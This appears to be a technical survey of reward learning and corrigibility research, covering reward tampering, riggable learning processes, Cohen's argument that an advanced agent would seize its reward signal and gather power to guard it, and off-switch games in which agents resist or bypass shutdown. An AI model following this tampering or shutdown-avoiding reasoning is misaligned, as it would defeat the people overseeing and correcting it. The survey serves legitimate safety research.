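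Their main theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must also believe that the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, some reward function and value function together explain all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair the reward function ranks complete futures as the person would.

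The person's beliefs don't have to be correct. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly believes that it can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, so they prefer clips in which it moves left. An algorithm that assumes their beliefs are correct will infer that they want the robot at the left edge, while one with a separate value function can record that they expect being there to lead to good things.

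The researchers tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for estimating 25 rewards and 25 values. Learning was slower when the values were larger, and faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state.

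Even this accuracy might not be enough, because in the apple example an error of 0.02 on the same scale in the reward for the ladder traps the robot. The method also gives a single best estimate of each function, so a robot using it wouldn't know which states to ask about.

Marklund and Van Roy also examine what happens when the algorithm is wrong about how people choose. The table shows whether it would learn a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and, for choices based on advantage, a correct model of the environment:

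| How people choose between clips | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest of these options to assume, because the partial return is the special case in which every value is zero. But this assumption still fails if people judge actions by their advantage and have mistaken beliefs. The model also assumes that the person sees the whole clip and that their reward depends only on states the algorithm can observe.

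### Random errors and errors with a known direction

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study proxy errors in general. They treat the true reward as random and assume the designer loses some information about it when producing the proxy. In their model, a highly capable agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy. They ask how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the result to be safe.

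Their main result is a lower bound on this information, I, measured in bits:

I ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the average true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. p is the average probability that an agent produces the most attainable outcome when it tries to.

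If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the KL term is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human feedback, but perhaps not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need to identify millions or billions of safe ones. But the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If they are fairly common, the designer can identify one without describing it in full.

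The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent and follow the same distribution, so the agent can't generalise from one to another. A second theorem relaxes this by allowing known groups of outcomes that share a reward. The true reward must also be independent of what the agent can bring about, and the designer must fix the proxy in advance.

Goal uncertainty alone doesn't avoid the bound. An agent that maximises the mean of the true reward given the proxy does at least as well as one that takes the proxy literally, but it needs just as much information to be safe. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want while it acts, and Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a possible solution. Another is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy with very little information can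 still do better than acting without any, if the agent stays close enough to a harmless default policy.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that such probabilities should represent the designer's uncertainty. A designer may be able in principle to write down everything they want, but they don't know what the finished specification will be until they write it. The researchers also compare the agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a simple sequence of events that has no connection to what people want. They no longer use an agent with an unrelated goal as a reference point, because its performance depends on facts about the environment that are hard to know.

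Unlike a generic error, conflation has a predictable direction. With κ = 0.03, it raises the proxy reward for the ladder by 2.94. A random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.94 would trap the robot only about a quarter of the time. Random errors made independently by several designers also tend to cancel out, but people who all choose by value will all overrate the ladder.

The general theorem doesn't cover most conflated rewards. It assumes that, once we know the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. A reward that incorporates someone's accurate beliefs about what leads to what does contain such information.

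On the other hand, a robot can undo an error if it knows how the error arose. Suppose the apple robot has learned rewards of 0 for waiting, 97.06 for the ladder and 99.03 for picking the apple, and knows that these are really values. It can subtract from each state's value the average value of the next state under the apple-picking policy. This gives −0.97, −1.97 and 99.03, which are the true rewards of 0, −1 and 100, each lowered by 0.97. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best, so the robot picks the apples.

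The correction depends on what the owner believes. If they think apples ripen ten times as often as they do, the robot will infer a reward of −8.4 for a day on the ladder and 92.6 for an apple, but it will still pick apples. A mistake about which moves are possible can do more harm, as with the person who thought the grid wrapped around. A robot that assumed this person was right would keep walking into the left wall.

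## Does treating reward as evidence remove the motive to tamper with it?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent that treats its reward as evidence about its goal would not tamper with the reward, because a reading it had manufactured would be misleading evidence. If the household robot knows that a covered sensor always gives a high reading, it learns nothing about the room by covering the sensor.

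Whether treating reward as evidence removes the motive to tamper with it depends on how the agent interprets a reading it has altered. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses reward only as evidence about its goal but still tampers with the reward.

### An agent that believes every reading

In value reinforcement learning, the agent has a list of candidate goals, and each candidate u gives every state s a value u(s). The agent takes one action, ends up in a state and receives a reading r. If the sensor is accurate, r is the value of that state under the true goal. But the state includes the condition of the sensor, so an action can change the sensor, and therefore the reading, as well as the rest of the world.

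Suppose the agent updates as though every reading were honest. It rules out each candidate that gives the state a value other than r and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then values an action as follows, summing over states, readings and goals:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, B(r | s) is the probability of reading r in that state, and C(u | s, r) is the posterior probability of goal u. Every goal that is still possible after the update assigns the value r to state s, so the average of u(s) over these goals is also r. The formula therefore reduces to the expected reading, which an ordinary reward maximiser also maximises, so the two agents choose the same actions, including tampering.

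In the paper's example, an agent playing chess is unsure which of two goals it has:

| Candidate goal | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true goal) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can choose the position and what its sensor reports. It loses on purpose and sets the sensor to report 1. Only u₂ gives losing a value of 1, so the posterior probability of u₂ rises from 1/3 to 1, and the agent values the action at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under either goal, so the agent prefers to make the easier goal look true by losing and tampering, which is worth −1 under the true goal. Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem when agents learn from people's actions or advice, since an agent could alter its record of those too.

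The agent goes wrong because it uses two models of its sensor. It predicts the reading with a model in which an altered sensor always reports 1, then interprets the reading with a model in which every sensor is accurate. An agent with a single model can't expect an observation to push its beliefs in a particular direction, because its posterior, averaged over everything it might observe, must equal its present probabilities. The chess agent violates this rule because it gives u₂ a probability of 1/3 but expects to become certain of it.

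### Forbidding actions that would persuade the agent

Everitt and Hutter keep both models but allow the agent to take an action only if the models agree about every state it might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reading r

Here C(r | s) is the probability that an honest sensor would give reading r, given the current probabilities of the goals. After a loss, an honest sensor would report −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. An altered sensor always reports 1, so the agent is not allowed to lose and set the sensor to 1, though it is still allowed to lose with an honest sensor.

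The paper's main theorem says that the value of any permitted action is:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The reading no longer appears in the value calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent avoids losing. It can still learn from the reading it receives after acting. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing milk there should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

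The rule doesn't forbid all tampering. In a neutral position both goals predict a reading of 0, so the agent may jam the sensor at 0. If the two goals were equally likely, the agent could also make the sensor swap 1 and −1, and would then learn the wrong goal. The paper says the swap is permitted in the chess example too, but after a loss it would produce a reading of 1 with probability 2/3 when the goals predict 1/3, so the rule should forbid it. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to tamper in the ways the rule permits. Everitt and Hutter add the assumption that sensors stay accurate unless an agent deliberately alters them.

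The designer needs a prior over goals that predicts the same readings as the agent's own model in every state where the sensor is accurate, but doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find out where the agent represents the sensor's condition. To find this prior, the paper suggests identifying a few states where the sensor is certainly accurate and working backwards from the readings the agent expects there. Each state gives one equation per possible reading, so the designer needs at least as many states as the number of goals divided by the number of readings, and more if several goals imply the same readings in those states.

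The researchers tested this on a toy problem with five situations, four sensor conditions, seven possible readings and ten candidate goals. The sensor could be honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3, and the agent could move to any combination of situation and sensor condition. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered the prior accurately from two honest states, and under most settings the rule permitted only honest sensors. This confirms the calculation, but the researchers had told the agent exactly what each sensor condition does. A model learned from data would almost never match the prior exactly, so a strict rule might forbid every action. The paper leaves open how close the match has to be.

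### Using one model to predict and interpret

The agent could instead interpret readings with the same model it uses to predict them. If it loses at chess and sets the sensor to 1, the model predicts a reading of 1 with certainty under both goals, so the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3. The action is worth −1/3, and the agent has no reason to take it. De Font-Reaulx's claim is correct for this agent, which discounts the altered reading as people discount an optical illusion they know about.

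Everitt and Hutter say in an appendix that an agent built this way would probably solve the tampering problem directly, without any rule about permitted actions. They doubt anyone could build it in most settings, because the designer would have to specify, for every state, how the sensor turns the true reward into a reading. If the agent represents states as patterns of activity in a neural network, the designer may not know which patterns correspond to a covered sensor.

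The claim doesn't hold for de Font-Reaulx's simpler agent, which feeds its readings into the temporal-difference rule, because that agent has no model of its sensor and can't discount a false reading.

If a robot relies on a single model of its reward signal and that model is wrong, it has no motive to tamper with the signal but may still do so. Suppose the robot can find its owner and ask whether to tidy the desk, or press a key that always prints "yes" on its own screen. Its model treats anything on the screen as the owner's answer, and it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the owner wants a tidy desk. It therefore expects the key to print "yes" 70 percent of the time, so it isn't trying to deceive itself. But it will still press the key if that is quicker than finding the owner, and it will conclude from the "yes" that the owner wants a tidy desk.

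An agent may also have a motive to tamper, however well it understands its sensor, if one of its candidate goals is a high reading for its own sake. Every reading, accurate or false, is consistent with this goal, so no reading can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest limiting the candidates to goals that depend little or not at all on the sensor's condition. They also think this goal's prior probability may be low enough to do no harm.

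### When the agent keeps learning

The theorem about permitted actions covers one action and one reading. An agent that keeps learning can also affect which goal it will pursue later. Everitt and Hutter point out that if such an agent were made to judge everything by its present probabilities as a safeguard, it would try to avoid learning, so that its future self would keep working for its present goal.

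Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy affects which reward function it will learn on average. To check, we calculate:

Σ_h P(h | π) E[R | h]

Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, π is the policy, and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the agent would consider possible after h. If the sum is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable. The child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor" and the chess agent that believes every reading both have riggable processes.

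An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse by every candidate goal. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her is then worse than asking the father by both the banker's reward (9 instead of 10) and the doctor's (0 instead of 1). The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss under some relabeling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

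They saw a mild version in their grid experiment. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her, heard the answer and walked back to the money, earning a reward of 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have earned by going straight to the money. Its learning process gave it the banker's reward function only after it heard the answer, so it gained nothing from knowing the answer in advance.

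An agent can still have a motive to interfere with an unriggable process. The agent still presses the switch that swaps a chess player's goal but not its side, even though this leaves the average unchanged. Everitt and Hutter's rule also works by keeping the average belief fixed, so it might permit something similar once the agent can act on what it has learned.

In another version of the grid experiment, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The agent asked the father because he stood closer. By its own measure, its average reward was 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, its true average reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walked farther to ask her. The agent could still choose whose answer would count, even though its learning process was unriggable.

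An uninfluenceable process, in which the goal is already a fact about the environment, avoids this. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one by asking what the agent would have learned under some fixed policy. For example, if we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope during the next hour, it can write the reward itself. If we tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but this gives it no information about its goal. However, the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. According to the paper, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

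### Tracing the motive through a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for tampering motives using causal influence diagrams, which chart an agent's actions, its rewards and everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. However capable an agent is, it can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A chain doesn't prove there is a motive, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

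In their main example, a robot should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. Its reward function is stored in two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the robot can change either by standing on it. At first the settings wrongly reward rocks, but they are corrected if the robot passes the user. The researchers work out what the best policy would be for several designs:

| What the robot maximises | What it does |
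|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its current settings, allowing for how later changes will affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current settings, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the settings alone, and collects diamonds |
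| The intended reward, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward the user would have set if the robot had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The fourth design treats the reward information it receives as evidence. In its diagram, the intended goal affects both the reward and the user's message, but the message affects the reward only through the robot's later actions. The robot therefore has only one possible reason to influence the message, which is to make it more informative about the goal. This is a more exact form of de Font-Reaulx's claim, and it requires three assumptions: the message affects the world only through the robot, it carries no information about how the world works, and the reward does not depend on it directly. The third assumption excludes the candidate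 goal in which the reading itself is what counts.

Even under these assumptions, a robot seeking more information might get it in a bad way, such as by forcibly interrogating the user. The designer must also specify how the user's messages depend on the goal, because the robot never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from data. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual model, in which people choose noisily but sensibly, doesn't describe data that the robot has tampered with. Everitt and Hutter found the same gap in 2016.

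The last design in the table partly avoids this gap. The robot can learn from experience how users correct reward functions and predict what they would have done if it had behaved safely, as long as users respond the same way in both cases. But it may then ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

A robot can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the robot's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. A robot that remembers taping up the pictures will still believe there are no diamonds in the goal area. This works only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot sometimes sees enough to form accurate ones.

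### Testing whether the signal is the goal

The agent described so far assumes that its goal is something other than the reward signal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would not assume this, and would tamper with the signal to find out whether it is true.

Cohen explains their thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that says how good the world is. We point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect this number. Everything it has seen fits two explanations. Reward might depend on the number on the box, or on the number the camera sees.

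The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box says 0.6, the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the camera is what counts, and the test costs it at most one step's reward. If the camera is what counts, the agent gains 0.4 on every step from then on. For an agent that plans N steps ahead, the expected gain from testing is at least:

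0.1 × 0.4 × N − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.04N − 0.54

With 1,000 steps to go, this is about 39. The result of the test is also certain, because the reward the agent receives comes from the camera. The agent will conclude that its goal is to keep a 1 in front of the camera. It then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper, and to gather as much power and as many resources as it can to guard it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably kill everyone.

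The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, discusses each of them and how it might fail:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It never considers where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It plans for the worst case, or stays close to imitating people |
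| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal | It has only ever encountered chess boards |
| The test is cheap | It plans only a short way ahead, or no longer receives rewards |
| If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Its designers seal it in a room with its operator |
| It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | No agent ever becomes that capable |

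Critics of the first assumption, such as Turner, argue that a trained agent need not be trying to get reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what produces reward and then do more of it. An agent that has learned to do this in games would probably try it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3 give this some support, since the later snapshots paid attention to what their grader rewarded. But a player who studies the scoring system doesn't necessarily want points from cheating. The example shows that a capable agent will investigate its reward, but it is less convincing about what the agent will do with what it learns.

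The third assumption matters most for the evidential view. An agent that is certain its goal lies beyond the signal will learn nothing about that goal from a piece of paper in front of the camera. Cohen accepts that an agent with experience only of chess would probably favour the explanation that reward comes from winning, because it is much simpler than one involving a computer and its memory. He expects the difference in simplicity to be small for agents that work in the real world and already know about cameras and computers. He thinks an agent that dismissed the other explanation without evidence would have to be dogmatic in general, and so less capable.

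That last step seems too quick, because a designer could fix the agent's goal and still leave the agent uncertain about how the world works. The harder problem is specifying what the reward signal is evidence of. The household robot's reading is evidence of dust on the floor, but also of how much light reaches the sensor and of the voltage in a wire. If the robot's goal concerned the light at the sensor, and it treated the reading as evidence of that light, it could tape white paper over the sensor without making the reading inaccurate. To treat reward as evidence, an agent needs some account of what it is evidence of, and if it learns this account from the readings alone, they will fit all three interpretations equally well.

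Cohen applies the same reasoning to the 2021 proposal to base rewards on beliefs. He thinks the proposal works only if the agent already has a correct model of its environment, which nobody can write by hand for the real world.

The fourth assumption fails for an agent that plans only a short way ahead. With 10 steps to go in the example above, and a test that loses the full 0.6, the expected gain is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, so the agent leaves the camera alone. The assumption also fails for an agent that knows it will receive no more rewards, because the two explanations then predict the same observations. Such an agent should maximise the average of the two rewards. Both lie between 0 and 1, so neither can dominate the average, and a sufficiently capable agent could nearly maximise both by taping up the paper and guarding it while also making the world as good as possible.

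Cohen puts inverse reward design in this group, along with an agent that judges each plan by what the agent would have learned about reward if it had followed a safe policy. Neither would learn anything about its goal from the test, so neither has a reason to run it. He considers them promising, but their understanding of what people want is less flexible as a result. An agent that can't test whether the signal is its goal also can't use later rewards to correct other mistakes about that goal.

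## When does uncertainty about the goal make an agent accept correction?

People need to be able to switch off a robot that can't correct its own mistakes about the goal. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about the goal and trusts the person at the switch.

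### The off-switch game

The game is a small assistance game (originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), so only the person knows the goal. Suppose the household robot is considering throwing out a stack of old papers. It can throw them out at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can tell the owner its plan and wait for the owner to let it continue or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

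The robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants the papers gone, which would make throwing them out worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −10. If the owner never makes mistakes, the choices compare as follows:

| Robot's choice | Owner wants the papers gone (60%) | Owner wants to keep them (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
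| Ask the owner | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot asks because the owner will stop it only when stopping is better. The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Asking before acting can have a higher expected value even when the robot is confident that acting is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5.

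The robot benefits from asking only if the owner's decision depends on what the owner wants. If lightning switched the robot off 40 percent of the time regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

### How much human error the robot will tolerate

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right. Asking is then worth:

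0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the owner wants the papers gone, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it asks only if e is below 0.05. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot asks if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) sets up the game in the same way, with two possible preferences and a fixed chance that the person acts rationally.

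The size of the possible loss also matters. If throwing out papers that the owner wants were worth −100 instead of −10, a robot 95 percent sure would ask if e was below about 0.34.

An agent therefore defers only if it is uncertain about the goal and trusts the person's signal. Uncertainty about how reliable that signal is can make the agent less likely to defer. Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to be faultless or to decide by tossing a coin. For a single decision, this is the same as an error rate of 25 percent. The robot will ask the owner if it is 60 percent sure of the goal, but not if it is 95 percent sure.

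Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

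Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves the action, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and a correction means the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the person's approval closely follows the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

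A robot is less useful if it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, customers got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more inclined to ask but less able to pick a good action to ask about, and this reduced the value more when the robot had many actions to choose from.

### Small changes that remove deference

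The hotel assistant gains only 0.5 by asking, so a small problem can change its decision. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's "yes" into "no" or the reverse. With the numbers above, the assistant should book without asking if the chance of mishearing is more than about 1.2 percent. Even if Alice knows exactly what she wants, the assistant's decision depends on how reliably what it hears reflects her preferences.

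Neth also questions whether an agent will always want to learn. The usual proof that free information can't be expected to do harm assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly can have a reason not to ask. Designers who want cautious robots therefore have a problem, because the worst-case planning that kept some robots away from lava can also make a robot avoid asking.

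In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine three other assumptions: that the game is played only once, that the person is rational and that asking for feedback has no downside. They find that minor changes to these assumptions can make the robot stop accepting correction. For example, a robot that is 95 percent sure about the papers gains 0.5 by asking an owner who never makes mistakes, so it won't ask if interrupting the owner would lose more than 0.5. They suggest treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, because a robot that sometimes acts without asking might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

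### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot compares the owner's error rate with its own, but it may misjudge its own. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that the owner wants the papers gone, but when it is that sure, it is right only 60 percent of the time. The owner makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5.

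*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is properly uncertain about what a person wants but may have a bug in its reward function. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference θ that only the person knows, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the robot learns about θ can change its choice, and it takes the risky action even if the person tells it to shut down. There is a 5 percent chance that the robot has the bug and the action is worth −50. This reduces the average result by 2.5, more than the 2 the person could gain at best.

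Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, whatever it believes. The person can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A robot without the bug takes the safe action and earns 1, while a robot with the bug ignores the first order but has to obey the second, and earns 0. The average is 0.9. But a robot with the bug will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a robot without the bug will then shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works only until it finds some small benefit in avoiding the button.

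Carey thinks the off-switch theorems can't replace a working shutdown button, because people need the button most when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. He argues for systems that obey shutdown orders as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns about a person's preferences from a series of orders. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person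 wants.

These results change if the robot has left out something the person cares about. Suppose every goal the household robot considers treats a clean floor as good, and the owner orders it to leave the bedroom dusty because a baby is asleep. No candidate goal makes this the best action, so the robot will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing features of the person's preferences disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

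An error in the rationality parameter β may do less harm. If a robot acts on the single goal that best fits the orders, doubling its assumed β only halves all the estimated weights, so it chooses the same action. A robot that also uses a prior might choose a different action, because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether the goal that best fits that order alone would have led it to do what was ordered. If its features are right, the action and the order should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

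A robot can also ignore correction because it misunderstands why the person is acting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they want the second. The person puts a block at the side. If the robot treats this as an ordinary demonstration, the probability of the first shape becomes:

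0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

This is still below one half, so the robot builds the second shape. If it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither of the person's moves can stop it, even if it assumes that the person never makes mistakes. But if the robot knows that the person may be choosing moves to inform it, it can treat the side and the top as signals for different shapes and identify the goal immediately. The paper acknowledges earlier concerns that interpreting moves this way is more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person, but argues that it makes the robot easier to redirect in any case.

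### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files, which works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version the computer has. The four combinations are equally likely:

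| Computer | Value of running version 1.0 code | Value of running version 2.0 code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only if the computer has version 2.0, since they can't tell which code the assistant has. This gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best strategy is for the assistant to run version 1.0 code without asking and ask only about version 2.0 code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the two share a goal and the person makes no mistakes.

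If the assistant could report which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows or if it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes the assistant defer less often in the best joint strategy. The average result never gets worse, but a designer who wants to keep control of the assistant can't assume that more communication will help.

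Several robots together may also defer to humans less than a single robot would. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that each accept correction when alone will still do so together. For example, two rival countries might each have a system that waits for human approval. If each system expects the other to act first, each stands to lose by waiting, and both may act without approval.

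### After the robot has learned all it can

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is correct and that people know which. It starts pursuing the first goal and sees its programmers approach the off switch, so it concludes that the first goal is wrong. Pursuing a mixture of the other two would be worth 50. Shutting down would be worth 70, because people would then pursue the right goal, though less efficiently than the AI could. It seems that the AI should let them switch it off.

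But the AI can also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal itself for a value of 100. An AI that expects to learn the correct goal later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal, and a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide.

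Making the goal impossible to learn from human behaviour wouldn't solve this problem. The AI would have no reason to think that people would pursue the right goal after switching it off, and it would maximise the average of the candidate goals.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and wants to learn it from us, but once we tell it, it has no further use for us. The post includes replies from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Yudkowsky's answers to them.

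Russell argues that staying on to observe people is an action they might object to, so unless the AI is certain that doing so is harmless, it should propose the action and wait, as in the original game. His argument holds if the AI thinks people are reliable, because a faultless person wouldn't switch off an AI that was about to achieve an outcome worth 100 in order to get one worth 70. If people do switch it off, the AI will conclude that either its estimates or the people are wrong. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies when the AI trusts its own estimates more than people's decisions, which is also when the robot with the old papers stops asking.

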